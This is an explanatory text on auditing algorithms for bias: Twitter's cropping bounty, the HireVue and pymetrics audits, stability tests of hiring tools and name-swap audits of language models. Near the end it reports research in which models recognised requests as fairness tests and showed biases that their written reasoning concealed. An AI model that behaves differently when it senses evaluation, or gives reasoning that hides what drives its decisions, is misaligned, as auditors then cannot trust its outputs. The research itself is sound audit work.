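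Twitter (2021) called its contest to find harms in the cropping model the industry's first. Anyone with an account on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, could enter between 30 July and 6 August 2021. Twitter shared the model and the cropping code and asked for evidence of harms that it had not already identified. Points depended on the type of harm, the number of people it might affect and how well the entrant explained why it mattered. Twitter's head of security was one of the four judges.

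More than 30 entries arrived, most of them in the last few hours, and staff had less than two days to grade them. Tech Brew (2021) listed the prizes, and Twitter later summarised the winning entries.

| Prize | Amount | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First | $3,500 | The model favoured faces that looked slim, young, light-skinned and stereotypically feminine |
| Second | $1,000 | It rarely picked people with white hair and sometimes cropped out wheelchair users |
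| Third | $500 | It favoured English over Arabic script in memes |
| Most innovative | $1,000 | It favoured emoji with lighter skin |
| Most generalisable | $1,000 | Adding a simple border to an image could prevent the crop |

The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, was a graduate student at the Swiss university EPFL. He used a computer-vision model to generate realistic faces with different features and compared how the cropper scored them. This resembles a correspondence study, although a face generated to look older may also differ in other ways. He found that the cropper gave higher scores to light skin and to "warm" skin, and a scale from light to dark can't capture warmth. *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, 2023) later measured skin colour along more than one dimension and also found biases in saliency-based cropping.

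Other entries examined problems that Twitter's researchers had probably not considered. One showed that the cropper focused on the last panel of a comic strip and so gave away the joke. Another, *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report*, used Yee and colleagues' method of joining random pairs of images to compare pictures associated with high and low incomes. Because Twitter had published its method in full, an outsider could apply it to a new group within a week.

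Kulynych said there had not been enough time for rigour and that his own entry had many limitations. He thought finding harms early was worth these shortcomings, according to The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021). That seems right as long as people treat the entries as leads to investigate. His experiment shows that changing a face could change its score, but not how often the cropper left older people out of real photographs. He also pointed out that many harms come from a product working as designed, such as a feed that spreads clickbait to keep people's attention. People looking for faults in a contest may miss those harms.

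The sharpest criticism came from Kayser-Bril of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, who objected in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* that Twitter had opened a relatively unimportant algorithm, which anyone could already test by posting pictures from a dummy account. Opening the code that ranked the timeline or matched users to advertisements would have revealed far more. But the contest was easier to approve with the cropper, because it was already open source and Twitter had partly retired it.

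Kayser-Bril also thought the contest was a bargain for Twitter. A member of the ethics team said that finding all these biases would have taken the company a year. The prizes came to $7,000, about two weeks' pay for a software engineer, and roughly 25 entrants got nothing. The average payout for a single security flaw was over $10,000. Companies pay more for security flaws because customers care about security and firms are legally required to disclose data breaches. Kayser-Bril saw no similar pressure on companies over bias and concluded that bias bounties would remain marginal unless regulators created it.

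Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful AI, praised the scoring rules for giving extra credit to entrants who explained the social context, but objected to awarding points based on how many people a harm affected. Those points gave entrants a reason to ignore small groups, such as trans people, who may suffer some of the worst harms.

### What each test added

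Twitter's first test used pairs of faces that its own staff had assembled, and it was too small to reliably detect the racial gap that the company later measured. Users then found pictures on which the cropper clearly failed, but Prabhu's 92 pairs showed that those pictures might not be typical. Yee and colleagues ran enough trials to measure the gap, and they also asked whether software should crop people's photographs at all. The bounty's entrants tested the effects of age, body shape, disability and script, which the company's study had not covered. The red-carpet audit found that the company's reassuring figure on body crops was badly wrong for one kind of photograph.

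Repeating the 2018 test with more trials might have revealed the race and gender gaps. It would not have revealed the problems with logos, wheelchairs or Arabic script, because people found those only by trying different pictures.

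## What did the published audits of HireVue and pymetrics check?

Unlike Twitter, which published its cropping model for anyone to test, the American hiring-software vendors HireVue and pymetrics kept their models private. In 2020 each paid outsiders to audit its software, and later published the results. HireVue's auditors mostly interviewed people, while pymetrics' auditors read code. Both audits reached conclusions favourable to the vendor. In 2026 other researchers analysed pymetrics' recommendations on real applicants and found racial disparities in a part of the process that the code audit had not covered.

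### The complaint against HireVue

HireVue's software records job candidates as they answer set interview questions, and employers can have it score the answers. On 6 November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission. In its complaint, *In re HireVue*, EPIC alleged that the company had deceived the public by denying that it used facial recognition while its software analysed candidates' facial expressions. EPIC also called the assessments unfair because candidates couldn't see their scores, find out how the software produced them, or opt out.

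EPIC warned that a model built from an employer's current top performers could repeat the employer's past biases. That is a good reason to test such a model, but EPIC's summary of its complaint contains no figures on how any group scored.

HireVue had said that facial expressions accounted for 10% to 30% of a candidate's score. It left them out of new assessments from early 2020 and announced this in January 2021, a year after the complaint (EPIC, 2021). HireVue (2021) said that software had become so good at analysing language that analysing faces no longer added much. The company's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told Kahn (2021) that nonverbal data usually contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power, and only 4% even for jobs with a lot of customer contact.

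These percentages measure different things, so they could all be right. Facial expressions could make up 30% of a score and still add almost nothing to its accuracy. An auditor who looked only at impact ratios could miss this, because every group can pass at the same rate even when a measure is useless.

### Interviews instead of code

HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's consultancy, to audit its software. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of the software, a ready-made assessment for students and other early-career candidates. The software analysed each candidate's recorded answers and performance in some games, then scored eight qualities such as communication and adaptability. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewed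 the rest.

In April and May 2020 the auditors spoke to HireVue's staff, one of its clients, an AI fairness researcher, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. They asked how the assessment could fail and what failure would mean for them. They arranged the answers in a grid of people and concerns, which ORCAA calls an ethical matrix. The auditors and HireVue then picked out the concerns that could make the assessment unworkable or unacceptable to somebody, and HireVue listed tasks for each concern.

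According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, ORCAA's auditors did not look at the code or training data of HireVue's software. Zuloaga said HireVue had not restricted their access and that ORCAA preferred to focus on how the software affected people.

The interviews raised problems that someone reading code could easily miss. Candidates with speech disorders might find recording themselves disconcerting. The facial analysis might send people with head or face coverings to a human reviewer more often, and it was unclear whether that would help or hurt them.

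Interviews can't measure disparities between groups, so ORCAA described HireVue's own tests, which compare pass rates by gender, age, race and ethnicity. HireVue would not release a model with clear evidence of adverse impact. If the evidence was inconclusive, it would advise employers not to reject anyone based on the assessment. These rules are sensible, but ORCAA published no pass rates for any group, so readers can't check how well the assessment met them.

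ORCAA also concluded that the models accurately predicted candidates' scores from trained human reviewers or psychometric tests. Predicting those scores is different from predicting who will do the job well. The hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness had a similar weakness. If human reviewers underrate people with a certain accent, a model that accurately predicts their scores will too. HireVue had compared native and non-native English speakers but had not yet studied regional accents.

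### The short answers

Before scoring a video, HireVue's software checked whether it contained enough to score. The software sent about 5% of videos to a human reviewer, for example because the candidate was inaudible. The audit prompted HireVue to compare this rate across ethnic groups, and the company found that it differed. A main reason was that minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue confirmed that its training data included enough short answers and then let the software score them, which closed the gap.

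This was the audit's most concrete discovery, but it is unclear whether the change helped anyone, because ORCAA did not publish pass rates from before and after it. Suppose 100 minority candidates give short answers. If human reviewers would have passed 30 of them and the software passes 10, the gap in referrals disappears but 20 more people fail. The software might instead pass more people than the reviewers would have. HireVue was also considering a follow-up question, such as "Could you say more?", which seems more likely to help because it gives candidates another chance to answer.

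HireVue also found signs that some groups were more likely to give up partway through an assessment. An impact ratio that counts only finished assessments leaves out the people who quit. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups start an assessment. In one group 90 finish and 54 pass, and in the other 75 finish and 42 pass. Among those who finished, the pass rates are 60% and 56%, a ratio of 0.93. Among those who started, they are 54% and 42%, a ratio of 0.78, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

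ORCAA listed each of HireVue's tasks as done, in progress or planned. It said it had taken HireVue's word for this and had not checked that the company had made the changes.

### The dispute over publicity

In January 2021 HireVue announced that, according to ORCAA's audit, its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue called the assessment that ORCAA examined "a representative use case", although ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. The audit did not cover the custom assessments that HireVue builds around a client's own measures of success, such as sales.

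Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution called HireVue's summary of the audit misleading, Tech Monitor reported. Liz O'Sullivan, who also criticised the Apple Card investigation, told The Markup that HireVue was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field" by turning a thoughtful analysis into marketing. HireVue answered that it had made the report public and that its press release had specified which use the audit covered. Readers had to sign a legal agreement before seeing the report, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*.

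Zuloaga told The Markup that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single case, and that the chosen case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates took. She may be right about the overlap. ORCAA had also encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" case, so the narrow scope was not simply a way to make the audit easy to pass. But HireVue should not have called the case representative when it announced the report, because its own auditor had declined to call it that in the report.

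HireVue has since commissioned other audits. HireVue (2021) announced one in April of that year, which examined its use of industrial psychology. HireVue (2023) announced another, which was to test for bias by race, gender and the two combined, as New York City's law on hiring tools requires.

### How pymetrics turned games into a hiring model

Applicants to pymetrics' clients played a set of online games based on psychological studies. Nobody won or lost. The games recorded how people played, as a sign of traits such as altruism or willingness to take risks. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how pymetrics used the results to build a model for a particular job:

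1. Between 50 and 100 of the employer's high-performing staff in that job played the games.
2. The software trained a model to tell these employees apart from a sample of other players in pymetrics' database.
3. A data scientist tested the model on a separate group, typically more than 10,000 past players who had stated their gender and race, with equal numbers from each group.
4. If any group's pass rate was less than 80% of the highest group's, the data scientist looked for another model that relied on different measurements from the games. If no model was both fair and accurate enough, pymetrics released none.
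5. Applicants for the job then played the games, and the model told the employer which of them to consider. It typically recommended anyone who scored above the 50th percentile.

Wilson and colleagues' audit covered steps 3 and 4. pymetrics advertised that every model it released satisfied the four-fifths rule, and the auditors checked whether its procedures ensured this.

### The Northeastern audit

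Four computer scientists at Northeastern University in Boston audited pymetrics. They signed a contract with the company in March 2020, did the work that summer and published it in 2021. They called the arrangement a cooperative audit.

The pymetrics auditors spent a day with the company's staff and received its source code and eight "notebooks", files in which data scientists build a model and record the results. One notebook was a blank template, and the other seven came from completed projects. Only one of those seven included its data. pymetrics had chosen five of the other six at random, and the sixth because the client had wanted extensive changes to the fairness tests. At the end, the auditors watched an employee build and release a model, to check that the company worked this way in practice.

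The auditors did not tell pymetrics in advance which tests they would run. If they found a problem, pymetrics would have 30 days to fix it before the auditors discussed it publicly. The company could review drafts, but the auditors had the final say over the text.

| Question | What the auditors did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Read the code | Yes, for two genders and five racial or ethnic groups |
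| Do the models use race or gender as inputs? | Checked the training data | No, and no obvious stand-ins such as postcodes |
| Could a client's bad data get a biased model past the tests? | Gave the code manipulated data | Every biased model they produced failed the tests |
| Could an employee release a biased model? | Examined the review process | The software would not stop it, but other safeguards made it unlikely |
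| Does the treatment of missing data distort the tests? | Filled the gaps in other ways and ran the tests again | Groups differed in what was missing, but the model still passed |

The fourth answer is the least reassuring because a data scientist could upload a model without running the fairness tests, and the system that received it would not run them either. pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors considered this reasonable protection against carelessness and malice.

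The fifth question was about missing data, since players sometimes skip part of a game. pymetrics filled each gap with the median value for all players, which could misrepresent a group that plays differently from the rest. Groups did differ in how much data they were missing and in how they played. But when the auditors filled the gaps using better methods, the model they studied still satisfied the four-fifths rule, even if an employer took only the top 20% of candidates.

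There is good evidence that pymetrics correctly ran the test it advertised. This evidence is much stronger than what ORCAA had for HireVue's tests, because the Northeastern team read pymetrics' code and tried to defeat it.

### What the contract left out

The auditors had agreed in advance not to question several of the company's choices:

- the four-fifths rule as the standard of fairness
- the impact ratio as the measure
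- the categories of race and gender
- the decision to test separately by race and by gender, but not for combinations such as Black women
- the practice of testing a model after training it, instead of building fairness into the training

pymetrics was interested in studying combinations, according to Wilson and colleagues, but feared legal trouble. If it chose a less accurate model in order to be fair to a group that regulators did not recognise, someone might sue. After *Gender Shades*, though, this was an obvious gap.

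The auditors also did not examine whether the games predict job performance, which they considered outside their expertise. They did not check what happened once employers started using a model. pymetrics reported that it tested each model every year on actual applicants and replaced any model that failed.

These yearly checks mattered because a hiring model, like Amsterdam's welfare model, could pass its tests and still treat real applicants unequally. The test group consisted of past players who had chosen to state their race and gender, and applicants for a particular job in a particular city may be quite different. Suppose a model favours quick reactions, which are equally common among Black and white players in the test group. If an employer's recruiting attracts older Black applicants and younger white ones, the model may pass far fewer of the Black applicants, because reactions tend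 to slow with age.

The auditors raised this concern themselves and called the yearly checks "a reasonable mitigation", but their only evidence that the checks worked was the company's own statement.

### Who pays the auditor

Wilson and colleagues worried that people would distrust an audit paid for by pymetrics, but also that working for free would exploit the graduate students involved and set a precedent only well-funded researchers could follow. They accepted the money as a grant to the university and received all of it before delivering their findings, so the company could not withhold payment over a bad result. They also published the contract and the budget.

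The auditors still had some ties to pymetrics. Four of the company's employees are co-authors of the published paper, though according to a note in it, the company's staff did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. The fuller report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, omits the section on how the company trains its models, which the auditors removed at the company's request.

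*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on how to organise outside audits of AI, cites cases from other industries in which companies compromised the auditors they chose, paid or employed. Neither the ORCAA audit nor the Northeastern audit contains any sign that payment changed a finding. The vendors' influence is easier to see in the audits' scope. Pymetrics paid the Northeastern team in advance, which protected its findings from pressure, but the contract had already determined what the team could investigate.

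An auditor who insists on broader terms may also lose the work. O'Neil told The Markup that companies most often turn her down because their lawyers fear learning of a problem they can't fix. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran Twitter's bias bounty and had founded an auditing firm, said she had declined audits when companies demanded to review them before publication.

### Four million applications

In 2023 researchers at pymetrics published a paper on how the company's models treated different groups. They found no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under the four-fifths rule, but they had combined the applications for every job at every client.

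Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained pymetrics' records for December 2018 to December 2022. The records covered about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings. The researchers counted an applicant as selected if the model recommended them.

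Combining all the applications gave a result similar to the pymetrics result, but testing each position separately, with a threshold of 0.8, showed adverse impact in many of them.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions combined | Impact ratio, all positions combined | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | The same, after correcting for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |
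| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |

The last column is there because a researcher who runs hundreds of tests will get some significant results by luck. At the usual 5% level, 772 tests would produce about 39 even if no position treated the groups differently. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It starts from each test's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in place k with

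(k / 772) × 0.05

For the smallest p-value the limit is about 0.00006, and for the hundredth it is about 0.0065. The procedure finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted results should be false alarms.

Bommasani and colleagues use the corrected figures as their main results but note that the uncorrected ones may matter just as much for enforcement. A regulator investigating one employer would test only that employer's positions, so it would have less reason to correct for hundreds of others.

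Adverse impact affects more people when a position is popular. The 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 26% of all applications from Black people, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. For positions with adverse impact against Asian applicants, the corresponding figures were 15% and 19%. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for Stanford HAI, gives the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications. If Black and Asian applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most favoured group, about 41,000 more applications would have succeeded.

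Adverse impact can also fall on combinations of race and gender, which the Northeastern auditors had agreed to leave out. Black women sent 44% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against Black women. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 26%, because dividing people into more groups tends to raise the highest selection rate, against which each group is compared.

### How pooling hides a disparity

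Suppose an employer has two jobs, and 100 people from each of two groups apply for each job. For the first job, 60% of group A and 40% of group B pass. For the second, the rates are reversed. Each job has an impact ratio of 40/60, or 0.67, and a z of about 2.8, so each shows adverse impact. But over both jobs, each group has 100 passes from 200 applications, so both selection rates are 50% and the ratio is 1.0.

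Disparities in opposite directions probably don't explain most of the pymetrics result, since only four positions had adverse impact against white applicants. Pooling can also dilute a disparity. Suppose ten jobs have equal numbers of applicants, and each passes 60% of group A. Nine pass 57% of group B, and the tenth passes 36%. The tenth job's ratio is 0.60, but the pooled ratio is 0.915. Pymetrics' pooled data give a similar ratio, 0.90, for Black applicants.

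Pooling applications across jobs can even create a disparity that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose 70% of each group's applicants pass for one job and 40% pass for another. If 150 of group A's 200 applications go to the easier job and 150 of group B's 200 go to the harder one, the overall pass rates are 62.5% for A and 47.5% for B, a ratio of 0.76.

Frida Polli, who worked at pymetrics and co-authored both its 2023 paper and the Northeastern one, later defended audits that cover all of a vendor's clients at once. "If I change something in my algorithm it's going to impact all my clients," she said in Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar*. Her point is fair for components that all clients share, such as the games. Pooled data can also reveal a small but consistent gap that would not be significant in any single job. But pymetrics trained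 separate models for different jobs, and a fairer model for one job does not help applicants for another.

Pymetrics' own guide to fairness testing, which Wilson and colleagues quote, already told staff to test each combination of position and location separately. The federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule also treat each job separately. The 2023 paper pooled data more broadly than either, and New York's official guidance on its hiring law appears to do the same.

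The 2026 findings don't contradict the Northeastern audit. pymetrics could have tested every model correctly before release, and some models could still have had an adverse impact on real applicants. The yearly checks were meant to catch this. The company may have caught and replaced some of these models, since the data cover four years, but Bommasani and colleagues do not report what the yearly checks found.

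### Missing data

About 60% of the applicants in the 2026 study had no race on record, although pymetrics had told the Northeastern auditors that over 75% of players completed its demographic survey. The difference may arise because employers decided whether pymetrics could collect this information.

The researchers used only the race that applicants reported, and they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported it. This left fewer than half of the 1,746 positions to test for adverse impact against Black applicants. The researchers expect their figures to understate the total, since some of the untested positions probably had adverse impact too. That is probably true of the number of people affected, but the 10.6% could be too high or too low. The rate may be different among the untested positions, and people who report their race may differ from those who don't.

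The researchers also did not know whether an equally useful model with a smaller disparity was available, which would matter in a discrimination claim. They did not know how employers used the recommendations either, though they think applicants who were not recommended were very likely to be rejected.

### Rejected everywhere

Testing each position separately can miss harm to a person who applies to several employers. The researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture when many employers rely on the same or similar algorithms. pymetrics kept each applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for any other job the person applied for through its system. In a few cases, different companies used the same model, so a rejection by one guaranteed a rejection by the other.

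Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. The average application had a 41.8% chance of failing, so if four such decisions were independent, the chance of failing all of them would be 0.418⁴, or about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues made this comparison more carefully, using each position's actual selection rate, and found more repeated rejection than chance would produce at every number of applications. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% failed every time, but that was only about 20 people because 84% of applicants applied just once.

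To find out whether these people would have failed wherever they applied, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models. Everyone got at least 52 recommendations. Because people apply for far fewer than 495 jobs, the researchers also simulated applications only to jobs connected to a person's real choices by shared applicants. In that simulation, a person needed 25 applications for a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

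It is harder to say how much of this results from relying on one vendor because the researchers, as they acknowledge, had no separate measure of how suitable each applicant was. If some applicants are weaker candidates for the jobs they choose, separate vendors would also tend to reject the same people. The researchers point out that in a large correspondence study of 108 American companies, repeated rejections were about as common as chance predicts. But that study's invented applicants were designed to be equally appealing, so it lacked the differences in ability that could lead real employers to reject the same people.

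Other vendors' tools may behave differently, especially those that read résumés instead of scoring games. Bommasani and colleagues know of no practical way to get similar data from another vendor. They also worry that their results will discourage companies from sharing data or asking applicants about race, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers. Their own access to pymetrics' data ended on 31 December 2025.

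## What can outsiders learn about a hiring tool without its maker's help?

The researchers who studied pymetrics had its code or its records, which most vendors don't share. But anyone can apply for a job, and some vendors let anyone sign up as an employer. In 2021, for MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here’s what we found*, the journalist Hilke Schellmann and her team advertised an invented office job through two AI interview products, Curious Thing and MyInterview, and Schellmann applied for it.

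Curious Thing interviewed her by phone and rated her English at 8.5 out of 9. She then took the interview again and answered every question by reading the Wikipedia entry on psychometrics aloud in German. The software gave her 6 out of 9 for English, and the same score when she tried once more. When she read the same entry to MyInterview, it rated her a 73% match for the job, which put her in the top half of the people the team had asked to apply. Its transcript had turned her German into English nonsense, beginning "So humidity is desk a beat-up".

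A psychologist working with MyInterview explained that the software had judged her personality from her voice, not her words. Fred Oswald, who studies workplace psychology at Rice University, objected that intonation is not a reliable sign of personality. Curious Thing's co-founder said that nobody had tested the system in German before, which is a reasonable excuse for missing the fault. Still, a single case is enough to show that the software can give a good English score to someone who isn't speaking English, though not how well it ranks people who are speaking it.

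### What a valid test has to do

A valid test responds to what it is supposed to measure, and its result stays the same when something irrelevant changes. The German interviews are evidence that these products failed the first requirement. MIT Technology Review also mentions that Retorio, a German video interview product, failed the second. Reporters at a Bavarian public broadcaster found that it assessed candidates differently when they wore glasses or changed the background.

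Psychologists call this kind of consistency reliability. A test must be reliable to be valid, but a reliable test may still be useless. For example, a bathroom scale that shows 70 kg for everyone is perfectly consistent but doesn't measure weight.

Outsiders can check a hiring tool's reliability with only black-box access, by submitting the same person twice and seeing whether the score is stable. They would need to know how the people hired turned out to check whether the score predicts good work, and employers keep those records.

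### The stability audit

Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a systematic audit in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*. The team included computer scientists, a sociologist, an industrial psychologist and Schellmann. They tested Humantic AI and Crystal, which predict a candidate's personality from a résumé or a LinkedIn profile. Both score the four traits in the DiSC personality test: dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. Humantic AI also scores the "Big Five" traits, which psychologists have studied much more. The DiSC website advises against using the test to screen job applicants.

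The researchers tested assumptions built into the products without trying to settle whether personality predicts job performance. For example, both products let employers compare a candidate scored from a résumé with one scored from LinkedIn, which makes sense only if the source doesn't affect the score.

They recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University and paid about $3,000 for subscriptions. For each student, they prepared pairs of inputs that differed, as far as possible, only in one irrelevant respect, such as the file format. They compared the two sets of scores in three ways. A rank correlation showed whether the students stayed in the same order, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test showed whether scores tended to move up or down, and the sum of the absolute changes showed how far each student's scores moved.

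The rank correlation is Spearman's, which without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of people and d is the difference between a person's two ranks. Suppose a product ranks five applicants from PDFs, then ranks them again from plain text, and the top two swap places, as do the bottom two. Four people have each moved one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Even with ρ this high, an employer who interviews only the top applicant will interview someone else. Rhea and colleagues therefore used a textbook standard for tests used to make decisions about individuals, which sets 0.90 as the minimum and 0.95 as desirable.

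| What changed | Crystal, range across traits | Humantic AI, range across traits |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | Above 0.98 |
| A LinkedIn link added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile as the source | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |
| The same résumé, scored a month later | Identical | Above 0.96 |
| The person's LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

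The first row doesn't show which product handles formats better, because the researchers compared PDFs with plain text on Crystal and with Word files on Humantic AI. On Crystal, two students' steadiness scores rose from about 30 with plain text to about 60 with a PDF, while two others' fell by about half. The median hardly changed, so an auditor who looked only at the median would have missed the problem.

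The results for the source are the most damaging. The Humantic AI figures in that row come from only 27 students, whose résumés contained no reference to LinkedIn, but the Crystal figures are nearly as bad, and the researchers scored both sources on the same day. The last row is harder to interpret because the students may have edited their profiles and the companies may have updated their software.

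The researchers also worked out why a link changed Humantic AI's scores so much. When they sent it documents containing only an email address it had previously processed alongside a LinkedIn profile, it returned the personality scores for that profile. The product permanently tied email addresses to profiles, and in one case it tied a referee's address to the applicant's profile. Adding words such as "sneaky" to a linked résumé also changed the score for the LinkedIn profile.

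A week into the audit, Humantic AI noticed the researchers and offered to collaborate. To stay independent, they declined, giving up possible access to the model and its data. They also couldn't rule out that the company changed its software once it knew about them.

Rhea and colleagues conclude that neither product is a valid instrument for high-stakes decisions. That seems right for any employer who mixes sources, which both products encourage. But the audit used personality scores, not the "job fit" scores employers can use to rank people, so it can't show how many applicants would have lost an interview. It also didn't test for discrimination, since a score can be equally unstable for every group.

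### Ten applications with one CV

The campaign group Privacy International has since run a simpler test of stability on newer products. For *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, its staff signed up for free trials of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. They posted ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist (Privacy International, *Technical Annex*, 2026). One staff member then applied to every legal post with the same CV, and another did the same for the technologist posts.

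Talenteria's scores for the legal officer ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and those for the technologist from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal's scores varied less, and it gave the technologist 28% in eight of ten cases. Talenteria also offered video interviews with an AI interviewer. The staff gave the same scripted answers each time, but the legal officer's scores still ranged from 4.9 to 6.0.

These differences matter most near a cut-off. The staff repeated the applications with Talenteria set to reject anyone who scored below 6. Two of the ten identical legal officer applications scored below 6, while the technologist's scores were all too low for the variation to matter. The software also applied the rule inconsistently, rejecting two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score.

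Ten applications are enough to disprove the claim that the same CV always gets the same score. But the test covered only two people and two jobs, so it can't show how much scores vary for most applicants. It also can't show how employers on these platforms use the scores.

The group's other main finding, that both platforms favoured CVs written by ChatGPT, is weaker. The staff had given ChatGPT the full job advertisement, while their own CVs were bare lists of education and work, so the two versions differed in how closely they matched the advertisement as well as in who wrote them. The largest gap on Talenteria, 3.67 points, is between the best score for an AI-written CV and the worst for a human-written one. Still, a high score is hard to defend for a CV that has the placeholder "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]" where the degree should be.

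Manatal did not reply to the group. Talenteria (2026) accepted that its scores may vary somewhat and pointed out that human reviewers also disagree about the same CV. It said its product should not be the sole basis for a rejection. It also said it had since replaced the AI models and let recruiters override the score. It releases a new version about once a month, so the published figures describe software that employers no longer use.

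### Swapping names for a language model

Talenteria's scores come from OpenAI's language models, which researchers can also test directly. They give a model a résumé and request a score, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking, then change the name and repeat the request. This is a correspondence study with the model in place of the employer. It costs far less than a study of real employers, and the same model can assess both versions without the first affecting the second result.

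Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran one of the largest audits. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level American jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in a pair differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white. The researchers gave each of 14 models one candidate at a time, and the model output "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone screen.

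With pairs, only those in which the two candidates get different answers reveal a preference. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, said yes to just the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and to just the Black-named one in 443. The difference is 510 out of 24,024 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. To check that this isn't luck, the researchers used McNemar's test:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

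With b = 953 and c = 443, the result is about 186, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Some of the results were:

| Model | Released | Gap in favour of white names, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 |
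| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most of the later models favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that companies trying to make their models behave well overcorrected at first and less so later. That fits OpenAI's three models, but one model is weak evidence about all the models released in 2023.

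### Why the studies disagree

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five recent models 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. Across the five models, the gap in shortlisting between Black and white names was 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about 0.4.

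Their study also exposes a weakness in one common design. When they showed a model four copies of one application under different names, it always ranked them equally. When they asked an open-ended question about what such a request was for, 89% of the models' answers described it as a test of fairness or bias. But the models also ranked the copies equally when only a hobby differed, so the ties may simply reflect the identical content. To get a usable ranking, the researchers had to mix stronger and weaker applications. In those rankings, being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any name did. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), which used Indian names, likewise reports strong effects of position and no overall effect of names.

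*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found the opposite. The models it tested showed little bias when the prompt was simple. Adding details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. The gaps always favoured Black and female candidates, even though every prompt warned against bias. Removing names didn't solve the problem, because a model could infer race from membership of a college's alumni network. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias.

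Results also depend on what the researcher asks the model to do. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the men's versions higher estimates, by 1% to 2.8% on average. One of the five was from DeepSeek, and a different DeepSeek model had favoured women in Gao and colleagues' yes-or-no test.

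However, the men's and women's versions differed in more than name and pronouns. A man might be described as a "technical lead" and a woman as a "people manager", which are arguably different jobs. When the researchers tested these differences separately on 300 résumés, the descriptions raised men's estimates significantly in all eight tests, while the name, title and pronouns did so in only four.

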